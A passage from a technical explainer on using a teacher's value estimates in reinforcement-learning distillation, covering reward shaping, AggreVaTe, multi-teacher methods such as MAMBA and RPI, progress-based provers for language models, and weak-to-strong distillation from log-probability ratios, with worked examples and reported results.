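so it earns more for moving to states with a higher value under the teacher's policy. Over an episode of $n$ steps, almost all of the added terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \hat r_t = \sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t + V_T(s_{n+1}) - V_T(s_1) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t - V_T(s_1).$$

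The final state has a value of zero, and the student can't influence the value of the first state. Shaping therefore lowers the average return of every policy by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged. In the example, the returns for taking the main door, opening the full box and opening the empty box are 5, 10 and 0 without shaping, and 0, 5 and −5 with it.

With a discount, the terms cancel only if the added term is $\gamma V_T(s_{t+1}) - V_T(s_t)$. The critic's output also has to be set to zero at the end of an episode, or the student earns extra reward for finishing in a state that the critic overvalues. The version in a summary table in Czarnecki and colleagues' paper subtracts the student's value of the current state instead of the teacher's, so its terms don't cancel.

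Shaping does change how fast the student learns. On average, the shaped reward for an action equals its advantage under the teacher's policy, so the student gets immediate feedback on actions whose real reward comes much later. If the teacher is optimal, every mistake brings an immediate penalty. Bootstrapping from the teacher trains each action on that advantage alone, while shaping also counts the advantages of all later actions, which is why it still favours the full box.

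### A teacher with a quarter of its choices wrong

Czarnecki and colleagues compared these methods on 1,000 random grid worlds. They changed each teacher's preferred action in 25% of the states it visited. They then estimated each damaged teacher's values from 100 sampled episodes.

Students that only copied the teacher ended at about 2 to 4 points. Their returns rose at first, then fell because the students got better at reproducing the teacher's mistakes. Adding the environment's reward brought the final return to about 6.5, and using the gate brought it to about 7, which Czarnecki and colleagues describe as the teacher's full performance. They presumably mean the teacher before it was damaged, since close copies of the damaged teacher scored far less.

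Reward therefore accounts for most of the recovery, and the gate adds the last half point. Bootstrapping from the teacher's critic also beat copying but levelled off early. With a critic that output zero in every state, bootstrapping did very badly because only the immediate reward then counted.

### A corridor with a good teacher and a bad one

In another test, the student starts in the middle of a corridor and can step left or right. It gets a reward of 1 at the right end and −1 at the left end. In one version, each end is five steps away, so a student that moves at random would take 25 steps on average to reach an end.

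The good teacher always goes right. Students that copied it solved the task very quickly. Shaping was much slower, though still faster than learning without a teacher. One reason is that the shaping signal is weak. The good teacher would reach the right end from any square, so its values differ between squares only because of the discount, which was 0.99 per step. The table shows the shaped rewards for a first step from the middle and the undiscounted totals for whole episodes.

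| Critic used for shaping | Step right | Step left | Episode ending on the right | Episode ending on the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Good teacher's | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.04 | −1.96 |
| Good teacher's, signs reversed | −0.01 | 0.01 | 1.96 | −0.04 |

The bad teacher always goes left. Every method that copied its policy failed, while the student with shaping still learned to go right. The paper calls the critic in this test adversarial but defines it as equal to the good teacher's critic, so it's unclear which values the student received. In the harder case, in the last row of the table, the critic is wrong about every square. Each early step to the right then brings a small penalty, but finishing on the right still gives 2 more reward than finishing on the left, as it does without shaping.

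Bootstrapping from the reversed values would make the student pace between the two squares nearest the left end. The student would avoid the teacher's −1 but never collect the 1. This is consistent with the experiment, in which bootstrapping improved on the bad teacher without solving the task.

The danger for shaping is an inaccurate critic, so a bad teacher should do less harm if its critic is accurate. Even under the worst possible teacher's true values, no action has a negative advantage, because no action can be worse than the one that teacher takes. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that shaping with this teacher would penalise every action except the worst one, but that isn't the case when shaping uses the teacher's true values.

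### A gate with learned critics

In all of these tests, the students stored separate numbers for each state, and the teacher's values were either close to exact or set by hand. Czarnecki and colleagues left deep networks to future work. *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (Liu, Yoneda and colleagues, 2023) tested a related gate with neural networks on eight simulated control tasks. Its method, RPI, learns from several flawed teachers that have no critics.

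To estimate the teachers' values, the student plays up to a random step and then hands control to one of the policies for the rest of the episode. The rewards that follow train that policy's value networks. Let $f(s)$ be the highest estimated value in state $s$ among all the teachers and the student. The student's update uses

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + w\,\delta_{t+1} + w^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + f(s_{t+1}) - f(s_t).$$

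The student learns from a teacher's values when that teacher has the highest value. If the student's own value is highest, the update becomes ordinary actor-critic learning. The weight $w$ moves the method between Czarnecki and colleagues' bootstrapping, at 0, and their shaping approach, at 1. At 1 the values cancel as they do in shaping, which removes the bias from a wrong critic but makes the update noisier. Liu and colleagues used $w = 0.9$.

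Learned values can be wrong, so RPI uses five networks for each value function and measures uncertainty by how much they disagree. If the leading estimate is too uncertain, the student uses its own value instead. RPI also accounts for uncertainty when choosing which policy to give control to, using optimistic estimates for the teachers and a pessimistic one for the student. This way of choosing beat a version that used plain averages by 40% overall.

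RPI had the best results on all eight tasks, ahead of PPO without a teacher and four methods that use teachers. On a pole-balancing task, it reached a return of 645 with three teachers but less than 600 with any one of them alone, so the student combined what different teachers did well. The teachers were saved at different points in their training, which made them good in different states. The benefit of using several teachers may be smaller when one teacher is best in every state.

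For language models, the value of the first state is the success rate on the prompt, so the simplest gate turns distillation on or off for whole prompts. *Verify Before You Distill* distills only on prompts where the teacher passes a check.

### Shaping for a language model

Kwon, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning*, applied shaping to direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of responses, making the preferred response more probable relative to the other. The teacher, which also trained with DPO, has no critic, but there is a theoretical argument for treating its token scores $z_a$ as Q-values. Kwon and colleagues therefore compute

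$$V_T(s) = \beta \log \sum_a e^{z_a/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is a temperature, and add a multiple of $V_T(s_{t+1}) - V_T(s_t)$ to the reward for each token.

Kwon and colleagues trained a student with 1 billion parameters using a teacher with 8 billion. On MT-Bench, where another language model grades answers out of 10, the student scored 3.97 with their method, compared with 3.70 for ordinary DPO and 3.73 for the best rival method. The teacher scored 5.74. They also tried extra rewards that depend on the chosen token, which can change the best policy. Using the teacher's score for the token gave 3.61, and using its log-probability gave 3.43. Three other rewards based only on the state gave between 3.45 and 3.90, so a reward that in theory leaves the best policy unchanged does not necessarily help the student.

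The theory doesn't fully explain the improvement either. Both responses start from the same prompt, so the added terms cancel except for the teacher's values at the ends of the two responses. The proof for shaping requires those final values to be zero, in which case the added terms would have no effect. Any benefit from them must therefore come from nonzero final values, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Kwon and colleagues' loss also omits DPO's usual comparison with a reference model, which may account for some of the difference. They did not test weak teachers, and they warn that noisy values could interfere with learning.

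### Should a student inherit its teacher's critic?

A distilled student often goes on to train with an actor-critic method, and for that it needs a critic. It could keep the teacher's. When values are stored in a table, this is equivalent to shaping. Suppose that a student trains on shaped rewards with a new critic $U$ that starts at zero. The error that drives each update is

$$r + V_T(s') - V_T(s) + U(s') - U(s),$$

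which is the same as the error of a critic that starts at $V_T$ and trains on ordinary rewards. The two students make identical updates from then on.

A critic inherited from the teacher predicts the teacher's returns, not the student's. Suppose the teacher wins from one position 90% of the time and from another 70%, while a less skilful student wins 40% and 60%. The teacher's critic would steer the student towards the first position, where the student does worse. Spigler writes that a student that will continue with actor-critic training also needs to distil the teacher's critic, unless it learns its own during distillation. His PPD students learn their own by fitting a critic to their own returns.

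A student's score can fall when it continues training with a critic that distillation never trained. Green and colleagues trained students to copy only the teacher's policy. Further training on the game raised the students' average score, but in Q*bert the student with 25% of the teacher's parameters fell from about 28,600 to 20,600, and the 6% student fell from 23,000 to 12,200. An untrained critic could explain these drops, although the experiment didn't isolate its effect.

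*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* isolates the effect of pretraining the critic. The researchers copied an expert's policy, let the copy play, and fitted a critic to the copy's own returns. Across 15 simulated robot tasks, students with this critic reached a target return in 30.9% fewer steps on average than students with only a pretrained policy. In Walker2D, a walking task, they needed 56,100 steps instead of 190,600, including the steps used to collect data. The critic didn't help in three tasks, and at worst it increased the steps by 9.2%. A simpler alternative, training a new critic while the policy stays frozen, needed more steps in 13 of the 15 tasks.

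Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained robot policies on recorded data and compared keeping the critic from that stage with starting a new one. They warmed up the new critic on the same recordings for only 0.5% of the total training steps, and it generally matched or beat the inherited critic. In one puzzle task, the success rate was about 70% with the new critic and below 40% with the inherited one.

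The two results are compatible because the critics learned different things. The inherited critic in Li and colleagues' experiments had trained for a long time on recordings that included many failures, and its estimates stayed low even as the policy improved. The critic in the 15-task study had learned the returns of the policy that was about to continue training. Li and colleagues also changed how the policy was pretrained, so the critic may not explain the whole difference.

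A policy needs some protection from a new critic at the start of training. *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only* (2025) reports that weak pretrained policies got worse at first when they trained with a new critic, then recovered quickly. Adding an imitation term prevented the drop but could limit final performance. Updating the critic more often made the drop smaller. In *EVPO* (2026), language models learned two puzzle games with PPO. Training the critic alone for 200 steps before the first policy update improved results, and so did ignoring the critic's output for the first 25 or 50 steps.

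A critic fitted only to the starting policy can also go out of date. In *S3AC* (2026), 5.0% of a 35-billion-parameter language model's responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct at the start of training, compared with 61.8% after 1,600 updates. A critic trained only on the early responses would probably undervalue long responses just as more of them became correct. Pretraining the critic on responses from models of several strengths made it more accurate early in training, and the policy learned faster and finished with a higher score. The two critics also trained on different amounts of data, so the variety of responses may not be the only cause of the improvement.

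## When are a teacher's values worth more than its actions?

A student that copies actions learns what the teacher would do, but not how much a different choice would lower the return. Suppose a small student can't match its teacher everywhere and has to get one of two situations wrong. The first comes up ten times per episode, and the wrong action lowers the return by 0.01 each time. The second comes up once, and the wrong action lowers the return by 10.

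| Situation the student gets wrong | Mismatches per episode | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| The common one | 10 | 0.1 |
| The rare one | 1 | 10 |

Training on the teacher's actions favours the second student because it disagrees with the teacher less often, even though it loses a hundred times as much. The teacher's full action probabilities may not help, because a skilled teacher can give both wrong actions a probability close to zero. Its Q-values would show that one wrong action is much worse than the other.

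*Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives a more extreme case, in which a student is learning to drive near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the teacher keeps the wheel straight, which is very easy to copy. A student rewarded only for agreeing with the teacher, as in DAgger, may therefore learn to drive off the cliff.

### Training on the cost of each action

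Ross and Bagnell's alternative is AggreVaTe, short for Aggregate Values to Imitate. It changes what DAgger records:

1. The student acts up to a random step. In the first round, the teacher does this instead.
2. The student tries some action there, which may be a random one.
3. The teacher takes over until the end of the episode. The total cost from step 2 onwards is an estimate of that action's Q-value under the teacher's policy.
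4. The state, action and estimate join the data from earlier rounds, and a new student trains to choose the actions with the lowest expected cost.
5. After many rounds, the student that does best in validation is the final one.

A result called the performance difference lemma explains why this can produce a student that is better than its teacher. Take episodes of $n$ steps, and let $J_t$ be the average return when the student makes the first $t$ decisions and the teacher makes the rest. $J_0$ is then the teacher's return and $J_n$ the student's. As in DAgger's proof, control passes to the student one step at a time, so $J_t$ and $J_{t-1}$ differ only in who acts at step $t$. The difference is the average advantage of the student's action under the teacher's policy, in the states that the student reaches. Adding up all the steps gives

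$$J(\text{student}) - J(\text{teacher}) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{\pi_S}\left[A_T(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The teacher's choices have an average advantage of zero in every state. A student whose choices have a positive average advantage will get a higher return than the teacher, however often the two disagree. Suppose a student departs from its teacher on all 100 steps of an episode. On 5 steps it picks an action worth 0.2 more than the teacher's, and on the other 95 it picks one worth 0.01 less. Its return is 0.05 higher than the teacher's, although all 100 of its actions count as errors by DAgger's measure.

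*Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (Cheng and Boots, 2018) shows that DAgger is the special case of AggreVaTe in which the cost of an action is its distance from the teacher's action. Under that cost, the teacher is perfect by definition, so no student can do better. With the task's real costs, the error term in AggreVaTe's guarantee can be negative, and the student is then guaranteed to outperform the teacher. Ross and Bagnell's original version of the guarantee compares the student with the best possible action in each state, so it guarantees only that the student is nearly as good as the teacher.

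### Two ways that AggreVaTe can fail

AggreVaTe can steer a student towards states that only the teacher can handle, as a critic inherited from the teacher can. Ross and Bagnell describe a driver who can reach a goal by a short, narrow road between two cliffs or by a longer, safe one. The teacher drives the narrow road quickly and never falls, so its values favour that road. If no policy the student can learn stays on the narrow road, AggreVaTe still sends the student there, even though the student could have managed the safe one.

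The second problem is that later students can be worse than earlier ones. Cheng and Boots construct a task with two moves, where the student must use the same number $x$ for both. The loss is the squared difference between the second move and ten times the first, so the best choice is zero. The teacher always picks the best second move for any first move, so its values assign every first move a loss of zero. In each round, AggreVaTe sets $x$ to ten times the average of the first moves so far. Starting from 1, the student's choices are 1, 10, 55 and 220, and its loss rises from 81 to nearly 4 million. With a multiplier below 1 instead of ten, the choices converge to zero. The validation in step 5 matters because the last student may not be the best. Cheng and Boots also show that regularisation can make the last student reliable.

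### Results with neural networks

Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017), in *Deeply AggreVaTeD*, adapted the method to neural networks. Their version keeps no dataset from earlier rounds. It updates the student along $\sum_a A_T(s,a)\,\nabla\pi_S(a \mid s)$, which on average is the same as bootstrapping from the teacher's critic. They tested it on simulated control tasks:

| Task | Source of the teacher's values | Student's score, as a share of the teacher's |
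|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole (CartPole) | DQN | 125% |
| Swinging up a two-part arm (Acrobot) | DQN | 106% |
| Acrobot, with part of the state hidden from the student | DQN | 92% |
| Walking (Walker) | One continuation per estimate | 105% |
| Hopping (Hopper) | One continuation per estimate | 97% |

The scores are for the best policy found so far in each run, so they are biased somewhat upward. The Walker and Hopper students also began by copying recorded episodes from the teacher. Even so, these two students came close to the teacher or surpassed it with only one noisy continuation per estimate. On Acrobot, an untrained network almost never earns a reward within the 200 steps allowed, and reinforcement learning without a teacher often made no progress.

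Another test was to read handwritten algebra from images and work out which symbols belong together. The teacher was built from the correct answers. A recurrent network trained with the teacher's values got 92.4% of the links right, while the same network trained on the teacher's recorded actions got 81.3%. The standard deviations were about 10 points, nearly as large as the gap. DAgger scored 83.2%, but with a different kind of model.

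Sun and colleagues also prove that a teacher's values can greatly reduce the exploration a student needs. In a binary tree with rewards only at the leaves, a student learning by trial and error has to sample many of the leaves, while an optimal teacher's Q-values rule out half of the remaining tree at every fork. The optimal teacher's choice of direction would rule out the same half, so values have an advantage here over reinforcement learning but not over copying the teacher's actions.

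### How accurate the values have to be

A small error in the values can lead to very poor performance if it changes the ranking of the actions. *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018) illustrates this with two rows of states. At every step the agent chooses which row to be in next, and each step in the bottom row carries a penalty of 1. The correct values differ by 1 between the rows. If the estimates are wrong by just over 0.5, which is enough to make the bottom row look slightly better, an agent that acts on them will choose the bottom row at every step.

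Their remedy, THOR, has the student plan further ahead by maximising the real rewards of the next $k$ steps plus the estimated value of the state it then reaches. In the two-row example, two steps are enough, because the real penalty for the next visit to the bottom row then outweighs the tiny error in the estimates.

In general, let $\varepsilon$ be the error in the values and $\gamma$ the discount. A student that looks one step ahead can lose about $\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ compared with the best policy, and one that looks $k$ steps ahead loses at most about $\varepsilon\gamma^k/(1-\gamma^k)$. With a discount of 0.99, and leaving out constant factors, this gives:

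| Steps planned ahead | Possible loss, as a multiple of the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99 |
| 10 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.6 |

These formulas measure error as the distance between the teacher's values and the best policy's values. A mediocre teacher therefore counts as inaccurate even if its critic predicts the teacher's own returns perfectly, and a student has to plan further ahead to do much better than its teacher. Longer plans are harder to learn because the rewards over many steps are noisier. Planning over the whole episode is ordinary reinforcement learning with reward shaping.

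The experiments used a critic fitted to recorded teacher episodes that covered only a small part of each task. On four tasks with continuous movements, including Hopper, the student had to plan over about 20% to 30% of the episode to do well, and it learned very little with a one-step plan. On the simpler Mountain Car task, a one-step plan did well on average. In the continuous tasks, shaping over the whole episode beat reinforcement learning without a teacher, so even these rough values were useful when the student didn't depend on them too heavily.

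### Combining the values of several teachers

Values can also settle disagreements between teachers. If two teachers recommend different actions, the actions alone don't show which teacher is right. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal, 2020) takes the highest value that any teacher has in each state, $f(s) = \max_k V_k(s)$, and trains the student to choose the action with the highest $r + f(s')$.

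Suppose a game has two stages, each worth 1 point. One teacher wins only the first stage and the other wins only the second, so both have a return of 1. Picking a teacher at random at each stage also gives an average return of 1. At the start of the second stage, $f$ is 1 because the second teacher can win from there, whether or not the first stage was won. Winning the first stage therefore gives a total of 2 and losing it gives 1, so the student learns to win both.

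Following the teacher with the highest value in each state is also at least as good as following any single teacher. If one teacher has the highest value in every state, this rule only reproduces that teacher, whereas looking one step ahead can still improve on it. However, neither rule is better than the other in every task.

Their method, MAMBA, a forerunner of RPI, estimates the teachers' values in the same way, from episodes that each teacher finishes for the student. It guarantees that the best student found will earn at least as much reward as the best teacher for each starting state, plus whatever looking ahead adds, minus three losses. The first comes from the limits of the student's network. The second comes from noise and shrinks with the square root of the number of training rounds. The third comes from systematic errors in the value estimates, and more rounds don't remove it.

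Like RPI, MAMBA has a weight that runs from 0 (one-step planning) to 1 (full reinforcement learning). With one teacher on CartPole, a student trained with a weight of 0 improved quickly but levelled off below the best possible score. A weight of 0.9 gave the best results and 0.5 the worst. Cheng and colleagues also tried one, two, four and eight partly trained teachers on other control tasks. Adding teachers that were strictly weaker than the first often helped. The benefit shrank on the more complex tasks because each extra teacher needs its own value network and the number of practice episodes stayed the same.

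The later method in *Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles* needs fewer practice episodes than MAMBA because it chooses which teacher should take over. Liu and colleagues point out that both methods still struggle when all the teachers are poor, so RPI also uses the student's own values.

### When a strong teacher's values are uninformative

Accurate values from an excellent teacher can still be useless to a weak student. Suppose a student solving a mathematics problem writes either a useful step or one that just restates the question. A teacher that succeeds 98% of the time from either position gives both steps the same value. A weaker teacher might succeed 60% of the time after the useful step and 30% after the restatement, and the student can learn from this difference.

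Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, studied this with language models. They call the model whose success rates supply the values a prover. The student never copies the prover's text. It trains on

$$Q_S(s,a) + \alpha\,A_P(s,a),$$

where $Q_S$ is the student's own chance of success after a step, $A_P$ is the change that the step makes to the prover's chance of success, and $\alpha$ sets the balance.

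It is important to train the student on the change in the prover's success rate, rather than on the rate itself. Students trained on a strong prover's success rates learned only to rephrase the question, because that kept the prover's success rate high. The student also can't usefully be its own prover, because ordinary reinforcement learning already uses the student's own advantages.

One way to get provers of different strengths is to give the student $K$ attempts and count a success if any of them is correct. If one attempt succeeds with probability $q$, then $K$ attempts succeed with probability $1-(1-q)^K$. Here is what happens when the student's own success rate is 20% after a useful step and 10% after a pointless one:

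| Attempts | After the useful step | After the pointless step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| 4 | 59% | 34% | 25 points |
| 32 | 99.9% | 96.6% | 3 points |

Setlur and colleagues also derive a condition for a good prover. For a small update, and up to constant factors, the student's average improvement is at least

$$\mathbb{E}_s\left[\operatorname{Var}_{a\sim\pi_S}\!\big(A_P(s,a)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_S}\big[A_P(s,a)\,A_S(s,a)\big]\right].$$

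The last lines of the proof have a minus sign before the second term, but the step before them gives a plus. The first term is large when the prover's advantages differ between the steps the student takes. The second is negative when the prover tends to favour steps that hurt the student. If the two steps in the example are equally likely, the bound with four attempts is about four times as large as with one, and with 32 attempts it is less than a quarter as large as with one. The prover's overall success rate doesn't appear in the condition, so a prover can be weaker than its student.

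The experiments used Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH. Adding the prover's advantages to reinforcement learning raised accuracy by more than 7 percentage points over training on final answers alone, for both the 2B and the 9B student. The students also needed only about a sixth of the training to reach the same accuracy. The 2B prover was the best choice for both students, although both soon outperformed it.

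They also used the advantages to choose between partial solutions while a model was answering. Four attempts worked better than 2 or 32. With separate models as provers, the 2B model did best with the 9B prover and the 9B model with the 27B prover, but the 27B model did better with the 9B prover than with one of its own size. The best prover was often stronger than the student, though never by a wide margin in these tests. These are early results from 2024 models, which wrote responses of at most 512 tokens during reinforcement learning.

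### The price of estimating values

If the teacher has no critic or Q-values, estimating its action values requires running extra episodes or continuations. Ross and Bagnell note that AggreVaTe can need a whole episode for each estimate, whereas DAgger gets a label at every step, so a 100-step episode may yield one estimate for AggreVaTe but 100 labels for DAgger. They suggest starting with DAgger and switching to AggreVaTe only to refine a student that is already reasonable.

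For language models, Setlur and colleagues sampled 20 continuations from each partial solution and collected more than 300,000 estimates for each base model, or about 6 million continuations. An estimate from 20 continuations still has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, larger than many of the differences it is used to measure. They therefore trained a 9-billion-parameter network on the estimates, which smooths out some of the noise and can score new steps without further continuations.

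### Values from two versions of a teacher

Reward training leaves behind another source of values that needs no continuations at all. Suppose that a developer trains a model on reward, with a penalty $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original model $\pi_0$. The best policy for this objective is $\pi_T(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$, where $R(y)$ is the reward for a whole response. Taking logarithms gives

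$$\log\frac{\pi_T(y)}{\pi_0(y)} = \frac{R(y)}{\beta} - \text{constant},$$

with the same constant for every response to a given prompt. Anyone with both versions of the model can therefore recover the reward, up to its scale. The same holds token by token, where the log-ratio is the token's advantage divided by $\beta$, with the KL penalties counted as part of the reward.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker teacher to improve a stronger student. The student writes its own responses, and the reward for each token is the log of the ratio between the probability the teacher gives it after reward training and the probability it gave before. A KL penalty keeps the student close to its starting point. Because each token is credited only with its own log-ratio, and not with those of later tokens, the update is close to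 AggreVaTe's. The difference is that AggreVaTe estimates an action's value by having the teacher continue from it, while this method compares two saved versions of the teacher.

A single token illustrates the difference from ordinary on-policy distillation. Suppose reward training raised the teacher's probability for the token from 0.2 to 0.4, and a stronger student already gives it 0.9. Ordinary distillation compares the teacher with the student, so the score is $\log(0.4/0.9) = -0.81$, which lowers the student's probability for a good token. The log-ratio between the teacher after and before reward training is $\log(0.4/0.2) = +0.69$, which favors the token.

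The main experiment used JustRL-1.5B as the teacher and R1-Distill-1.5B as the teacher's earlier version. The table gives accuracy on two years of AIME competition problems.

| Model | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | AIME 2025, before | AIME 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (reward training) | 28.5% | 51.3% | 24.0% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B student | 48.3% | 58.3% | 36.8% | 43.2% |
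| R1-Distill-7B student | 56.7% | 63.1% | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B student | 72.5% | 77.6% | 65.6% | 68.8% |

The last two students were better than the teacher before training and still improved. When R1-Distill-7B trained on JustRL's probabilities in the ordinary way, its AIME 2024 score fell from 56.7% to about 50%. The teacher's values were therefore useful to this student, even though copying the teacher's actions lowered its score. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the smaller gains amount to one or two problems. A second pair of teachers, from a different training pipeline, gave similar gains, but those teachers were stronger than their students.

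Training the student took about 4 hours on 8 GPUs, or 32 GPU-hours, excluding the teacher's own reward training. In a comparison that included the teacher's training, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took 5,120 GPU-hours for a 1.5B model and 10,240 for a 7B model. Training the 1.5B model and transferring the result gave the 7B model a higher score than training it directly for the same number of steps, with about half the compute. The transfer worked less well from a teacher that had trained for only 300 steps.

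The theory assumes that the teacher's reward training used a KL penalty and reached the best possible policy, which real training only approximates. The log-ratios also become unreliable on text that neither version of the teacher would write. In one test, after 40 updates, a student trained on responses of up to 2,000 tokens scored 48.8%, while one trained on responses of up to 6,000 tokens scored 45.6%. Feng and colleagues suggest that the later parts of the longer responses gave large but misleading log-ratios. The best strength for the KL penalty differed between pairs of models, and their method adjusts it automatically during training. A higher average log-ratio didn't reliably mean higher accuracy, so a developer would still need to check the student's accuracy on real problems to know when to stop training.
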